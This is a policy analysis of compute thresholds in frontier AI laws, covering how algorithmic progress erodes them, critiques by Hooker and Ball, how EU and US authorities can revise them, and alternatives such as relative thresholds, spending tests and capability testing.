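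Errors in the data also widen the range. A researcher who compares two models released a year apart could be wrong about each model's compute by a factor of 2.2. If *g* is really 6 and one estimate is too high while the other is too low, the researcher could find a value as low as 1.2 or as high as 29.

The rate at the top of the range is very unlikely to have lasted long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If the compute needed fell 60-fold each year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 three years later with about 10^20 operations, or half a week on one A100. If it fell 3-fold each year, the developer would have needed about 8 × 10^23 operations, which is much more plausible.

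### When the best model is not the largest

A compute threshold works best when the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that this had consistently been true of frontier language models, so new dangers would probably appear first in the largest ones.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out that February and disappointed many people. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

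Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers divided their compute. Most had used about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for later training, until the reasoning techniques made later training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on later training could now get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on initial training and the same $2 million on later training. OpenAI could in principle have used the new techniques on a larger model, but it would have needed more experiments, data and time while its rivals were gaining customers.

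GPT-5 may even have been below the American threshold. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 probably used less. But the GPT-4.5 estimate is imprecise. If it is too low by a factor of 2.2, GPT-4.5 used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. So it is unclear whether a law like California's, had it been in force, would have required OpenAI to publish a report on what was then its best model.

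Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary. It reasoned that developers were increasing later training so quickly that it would soon take up a large part of their compute, and further progress would again require more compute in total. It therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026, but the index does not measure training compute.

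A training count also leaves out the compute a model uses when people run it. If a model solves a maths problem in 10 per cent of independent attempts, it has an 88 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 20 attempts, with no extra training. Better data and the software around a model can also make it more capable without adding much to the count.

Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity generally. If developers move compute from training models to running them, fewer models will cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning forecast, but models below the thresholds may be able to do more.

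### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the existing thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at a given scale. Without reliable predictions, legislators cannot know where to set a threshold.

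Hooker also showed that small models were overtaking larger ones. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which had 176 billion. She concluded that a fixed number was a poor way to track such a quickly changing relationship and proposed a threshold that adjusts itself. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a summary for policymakers, repeats the proposal. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in which models the rules cover.

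Some of this evidence concerns a model's size, which is only one part of its training compute. By the usual estimate, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 180 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes only 5.4 × 10^23. A smaller model can therefore outperform a larger one because its developer used more compute, and such cases are no argument against counting compute. Hooker's point about better data and training methods is a stronger objection, because these can improve a model without adding operations.

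She also observed that large models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, even far below either threshold. That is a good reason not to rely on compute thresholds for everyday harms. Her observation matters less for the American state laws, which target catastrophes.

### Do companies want to use less compute?

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, argues that because compute is a cost, developers would try to reduce it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Company size, which laws often use as a trigger, differs because companies generally want to grow. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

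Ball saw no good way to maintain a compute threshold. If legislators raised it to follow the frontier, it would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it alone, it would eventually cover much of the industry. He would use compute thresholds only for reporting, if at all, and rely more on existing law and technical standards.

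But leading developers have not reduced their total use of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A developer that can train the same model for half the cost can save the money or train a better model, and leading developers evidently prefer to keep spending. These totals include research and serving customers, so they do not show that every new model uses more training compute.

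Ball's argument therefore applies better to a company that needs a model of a certain quality, such as a seller of customer-service software. It will use the cheapest model that does the job. Frontier laws are mainly meant to cover developers racing to build the world's best model, who have less reason to economise.

### A filter that is good enough

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a first filter does not have to be perfect. Heim and Koessler call compute thresholds one tool among many. They think it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better, because the two can work together. They also want more research on the trends that should guide changes to a compute threshold.

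The filter can still be useful if dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models. In an example with invented starting points, the largest training run uses 2 × 10^26 operations, and a dangerous hacking skill would take 10^27 with today's methods. Each year, the size of the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6, and the compute needed for the skill falls by a factor of six. A frontier developer could produce the skill after about six months, with a run of 4.2 × 10^26 operations. After about 15 months, a developer could produce it with less than 10^26.

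For nine or ten months, then, only developers above the threshold could produce the skill. Officials could learn of it from those developers' incident reports and tests, and might help hospitals repair their software before the skill spread. The warning period would be about 18 months with *g* at 3, but just over three months with *g* at 60. It would help only if a developer noticed and reported the skill and officials acted in time.

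This defence works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. Regulators can give a harmless large model a light review, with little burden on anyone. But they may never hear about a dangerous small model, and a revenue test makes this more likely because it also excludes small companies.

An outdated cap does more damage than an outdated disclosure threshold, which can still give early warning. The cap would let any developer legally build what it was meant to prevent. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to stop training runs above a compute limit, but they concede that innovation would soon make any fixed limit outdated. Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the limit and restrict some research into better algorithms.

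### Fuel taxes, bank rules and a tax per operation

Other policy instruments also weaken over time. Congress last raised the US federal petrol tax in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the tax has lost over half its value. More efficient engines further reduce the tax paid per mile. A driver pays 0.92 cents a mile in a car that travels 20 miles on a gallon, but 0.61 cents in one that travels 30 miles, which is less than 0.31 cents in 1993 money.

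A bank threshold drifted in the other direction, because growth and inflation push more banks over a line fixed in dollars. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and critics complained that this already covered ordinary regional banks. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review found that weaker standards had impeded supervision of the bank.

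Compute thresholds age much faster than asset thresholds for banks. A bank with $35 billion in assets, growing 5 per cent a year, would take about seven years to reach a $50 billion threshold. A developer whose largest training run used 70 per cent of a compute threshold would cross it in about 12 weeks if the compute it used grew 4.6-fold a year.

A tax on each operation, like the petrol tax, would collect less for the same result as efficiency improves. The table shows the tax on training a model of fixed capability at a rate of $1 per 10^18 operations, if the first such model took 10^26 operations.

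| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Tax now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| 6 times | $100 million | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 60 times | $100 million | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

If the capability stayed equally dangerous, the tax on it would soon be far too low. Total receipts might still rise, because developers perform more operations every year, so legislators who watched only the revenue could miss the problem. To keep the charge on that capability constant, they would have to multiply the rate by *g* every year, and nobody knows *g* accurately.

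A percentage tax on revenue holds its value better. The 3 per cent rate in the House bill would bring in $60 million from $2 billion of AI sales, however few operations the developer needed, and inflation would raise the tax along with prices. If competition halved the price of a service, the tax on that service would also halve. The tax is a durable source of money, but the amount owed does not depend on how dangerous the AI is.

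Drift also affects who has to act. Opponents of the petrol tax could weaken it without repealing it, by blocking increases while inflation reduced its real value. Banks that faced stricter supervision had to persuade Congress to change the threshold, and succeeded after eight years. Two cases are not much evidence, but they suggest legislators are quicker to correct drift that burdens organised companies than drift that weakens a rule. With a compute threshold, newly covered developers will have a reason to ask for a higher number, while few people may campaign for a lower one until a small model causes serious harm.

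## Who may change the threshold, and what could replace it

Compute thresholds need updating as training runs grow and algorithms improve. The European Commission is mainly responsible for this in the EU, while the American states leave it to their legislatures.

### Changing the number

| Decision | Who acts | How fast | Who can block it | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the EU threshold | Commission | Within six months of adopting the change | European Parliament or Council | None |
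| Designate one model in the EU | Commission, alone or after an expert alert | No fixed waiting period | EU courts, if the developer sues | None on record |
| Exempt one model in the EU | Developer applies, Commission decides | No fixed deadline for the decision | Commission | None on record |
| Change California's threshold | State department recommends, legislature decides | Normally the January after a bill passes | Either house or the governor | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
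| Change New York's or Illinois's threshold | Legislature | As fast as a bill can pass | Either house or the governor | None, but New York changed its test of company size in March 2026 |
| Change the FRONTIER Act's figures, if it becomes law | Congress | As fast as a bill can pass | House, Senate or president | Not yet law |

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. In July 2026 the threshold was still the original 10^25, according to the Commission's official online copy of the article (*Article 51*).

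The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a measure that alters details of an EU law without reopening the whole of it. It must first consult experts from every member state. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

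A new threshold in the EU takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments block it, which is difficult. Blocking it takes a majority of all members of the Parliament, or at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. In California, a new threshold needs majorities in both houses before it can take effect.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and report to the legislature. It can recommend a new compute threshold, a different revenue test or a measure to replace compute, but it cannot make any changes itself. If legislators acted in autumn 2027 on its first report, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the report. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would by then be 17 per cent of what it was at the time of the report. Over six months,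 the longest objection period in the EU, it would fall only to 41 per cent.

New York's AI office can change what developers must report, but not which developers the law covers.

Europe's faster procedure has not yet produced a decision. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, had proposed regular review periods.

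The Commission also has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

### Adding or exempting one model

The Commission can avoid part of this problem by judging models one at a time. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets it designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. The criteria include the amount of training data, energy use, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. After six months, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only for new reasons.

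A developer that wants an exemption for a model above the threshold must send its arguments with its notification. The arguments must concern the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays under the full rules.

The developer of a model above the threshold has to show that the model is safe enough to exempt. If a model is below the threshold, its developer need not notify anyone unless it knows that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission has to find dangerous models below the threshold itself, and would often depend on researchers, complaints or the press to do so.

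The Commission may also settle disputes without a formal decision. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these talks fail.

### Changing what counts as training compute

Officials and judges can also change a threshold's effect without changing the number. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. If both count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is above the American threshold, but if generating the data doesn't count, the model is below it.

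*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that estimates usually leave out fine-tuning. The EU's count includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list harder questions, such as whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts, or the compute used by a model that keeps learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might count as a frontier model in one state but not another. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

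US federal judges now have more influence over such questions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, a forty-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now interpret the statute themselves, although they may give weight to the agency's expertise. The case began when the government made herring fishermen pay for observers on their boats under a statute that was unclear about who should pay. A similar dispute could arise if the Commerce Department charged AI developers for inspectors without clear authority.

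Under the old rule, a new administration could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another. Now, once a court has decided that artificial data counts, an agency will find it hard to adopt a different reading. This makes the law's meaning more stable across administrations, but it gives agencies less freedom to adapt an old statute to new technology.

Congress can avoid much of this difficulty by expressly authorising the Secretary of Commerce to decide what counts, or to set the threshold within stated limits. The Court accepted that Congress can give agencies such discretion. Judges then check that the agency stays within its authority and gives sound reasons. *Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so state courts can still follow their own rules when interpreting the California, New York and Illinois laws.

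### A power to tighten is also a power to loosen

An official who can lower a threshold quickly can usually raise it as quickly. If the Commission raised the EU threshold to 10^26, the number of models above it at the end of 2026 would fall from 77 to 24, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. The AI Act's text would barely change, but more than two-thirds of the 77 models would no longer be covered by the presumption of systemic risk.

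Legislators will therefore care who is likely to hold the power to change the threshold. In the new Congress, for example, Democrats who want strict rules may prefer a threshold fixed in the statute, even an ageing one, to one that a Republican president's Commerce Secretary could raise.

Legislatures could let officials lower the threshold but not raise it. However, it would then cover more ordinary models every year, leaving regulators less time for the dangerous ones. Alternatively, officials might be allowed to lower the threshold immediately for up to a year, with the legislature deciding whether to make the change permanent. They would need the legislature's consent before raising it. This would let officials respond quickly to a dangerous small model without letting them loosen the rules just as quickly. A sceptic who expects the need for regulation to fall would have good reason to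 vote against such a one-sided arrangement.

A range is easier to agree on. If a statute let officials choose any threshold between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, neither side could move it far. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a tenfold range covers only about 15 months of progress.

### Testing the alternatives

Legislators could also replace the fixed compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advise them to choose a trigger that fits the law's purpose. They also advise considering how early a developer can know that it is covered, how accurately anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. They want governments to be able to change which quantity the law measures, as well as the threshold's value.

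Experience with an earlier AI rule in New York is part of the reason outside checks are needed. Bommasani and colleagues note that the rule let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many companies given that choice may conclude that a rule does not apply to them.

Three invented cases show how the alternatives differ.

- **A cheap, dangerous model.** A start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue spends $5 million on a run of 5 × 10^24 operations. The model can plan attacks on hospital networks.
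- **An expensive, harmless model.** An AI company with $1 billion in revenue spends $2 billion a year on research. It trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations that translates well but has no dangerous skills.
- **A supermarket chain.** It has $50 billion in revenue, buys AI services from others and trains only small models to manage its stock.

| Trigger | Cheap, dangerous model | Expensive, harmless model | Supermarket chain |
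|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Not covered |
| One-tenth of the largest training run | Missed | Covered at first | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI research | Missed | Covered | Not covered |
| Measured capability | Covered if someone tests it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute filter, then capability tests, plus a power to designate | Covered if officials discover it | Light duties only | Not covered |

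### A threshold that follows the largest model

A relative threshold moves with the frontier. Suppose the law covers any model trained with at least one-tenth as many operations as the largest run so far. If that run used 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26, and the law covers the expensive model. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold in a year, the threshold rises to 4.6 × 10^26, and a new model the same size as the expensive one would be exempt.

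This keeps the number of covered models manageable without new legislation, and it suits a law meant to find new dangers where they first appear. It works badly for dangers that officials already know about, because at that rate of growth the threshold would pass the size of today's largest model after about 18 months. A developer could then train an equally large and dangerous model without any duties under the law.

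A relative threshold also makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether it will be covered, because a rival may finish a larger run in the meantime. The government could solve this by announcing a figure each January that applies for the whole year. It would still need to know how much compute the largest run used. Many developers keep this secret, so the law would have to make them report it.

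### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that much of the danger comes from the company as a whole. An employee might sabotage its safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a secret method for training powerful models. Many small models might work together on a task that none could do alone. They also mention OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A spending test would have put it under the same rules as OpenAI's larger models.

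Regulating the company also avoids disputes about when an altered model becomes a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, instead of publishing a report with each release.

Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did, while a large company in another industry may only be trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids the second problem, since it does not count a supermarket's ordinary revenue or stock-management software. It would still miss a start-up with a dangerous model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

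They expect a spending test to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But a dollar figure can also become outdated quickly. A developer spending $100 million a year would reach $1 billion in about 20 months if its spending grew fourfold each year, the rate Epoch AI found for Anthropic's compute. The test would still exempt most start-ups, but it would gradually cover companies well behind the frontier.

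A developer might split its research among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

### Measuring capability

A threshold based on tests for dangerous skills matches the purpose of a frontier law most closely. It would cover the start-up's model and exempt the expensive one. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach promising but note that people still disagree about which tests to trust. Test results also come only after training, so a law that relied only on them could not easily require a developer to protect its model from theft during training.

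Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities in their models, since finding one would bring new duties. The government could require every developer to test, but then even the smallest would have duties.

Testing every model also produces many false alarms. Suppose regulators test 1,000 small models, five of them dangerous, with a test that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The test would flag four or five dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones. Among 50 large models, five of them dangerous, it would flag as many dangerous models but only about two harmless ones. A compute filter is therefore useful as long as dangerous models are more common among large models than among small ones.

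### Combining triggers

The effect of combining two triggers depends on whether a developer must meet both or only one. The main duties in the state laws apply only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. This excludes the supermarket, but it would also exclude the start-up even if its next dangerous model used more than 10^26 operations. Covering any company that met either test would bring the supermarket in.

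Applying the rules in stages works better on the three cases. Developers above a compute or spending threshold would first notify the government and test their models, and only those whose models showed dangerous capabilities would take on the expensive duties. Officials could also designate a smaller model. The AI Act has most of these parts, but it applies the full duties to a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations unless the developer wins an exemption, so the harmless model would start under the heaviest rules. No combination of these parts reliably catches the cheap model unless someone outside the company can test it and has a reason to do so.

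### Leaving details to auditors and standards bodies

Legislators can leave technical details to private experts, who can change a test as soon as developers learn to pass it without making their models safer. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have some freedom to change their tests when judging a developer's precautions. Auditors are less useful for deciding whom the law covers, because a developer hires one only after it knows the law covers it.

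An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. When the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked by a second team, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A government could do the same for AI audits, although pollution is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk.

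Standards bodies, where experts agree on technical rules, can be slow, as the delay to the EU's high-risk rules showed. Companies also have the most staff to send to the bodies' committees. In the United States, an agency must keep control of private bodies that help it regulate. The Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in 2025 partly because a federal agency supervised the private company that helped run it.

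### Durable text and durable effect

A number fixed in a statute is more likely to stay unchanged because no official can change it alone, but its effect weakens as technology advances. If the statute lets officials change the threshold, the law's effect is more likely to last, provided those officials want the law to work. If they do not, they can remove much of its effect while the statute stays in force.

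A spending test probably needs changing less often than a compute threshold, so it may do somewhat better on both counts, at least while the biggest spenders build the most dangerous models. A relative threshold needs no further votes and leaves officials little room to weaken it. It keeps the law focused on the frontier, but allows the amount of unregulated danger to grow.

Legislators could combine a formula with limited discretion. The statute might set each year's threshold at one-tenth of the largest run reported in the previous year, and let officials designate smaller models or postpone an increase if they published evidence of danger. The formula would still apply if officials did nothing, a default that none of the enacted frontier laws has. In California, for example, the threshold will stay at 10^26 if legislators ignore the recommendations they receive in January.
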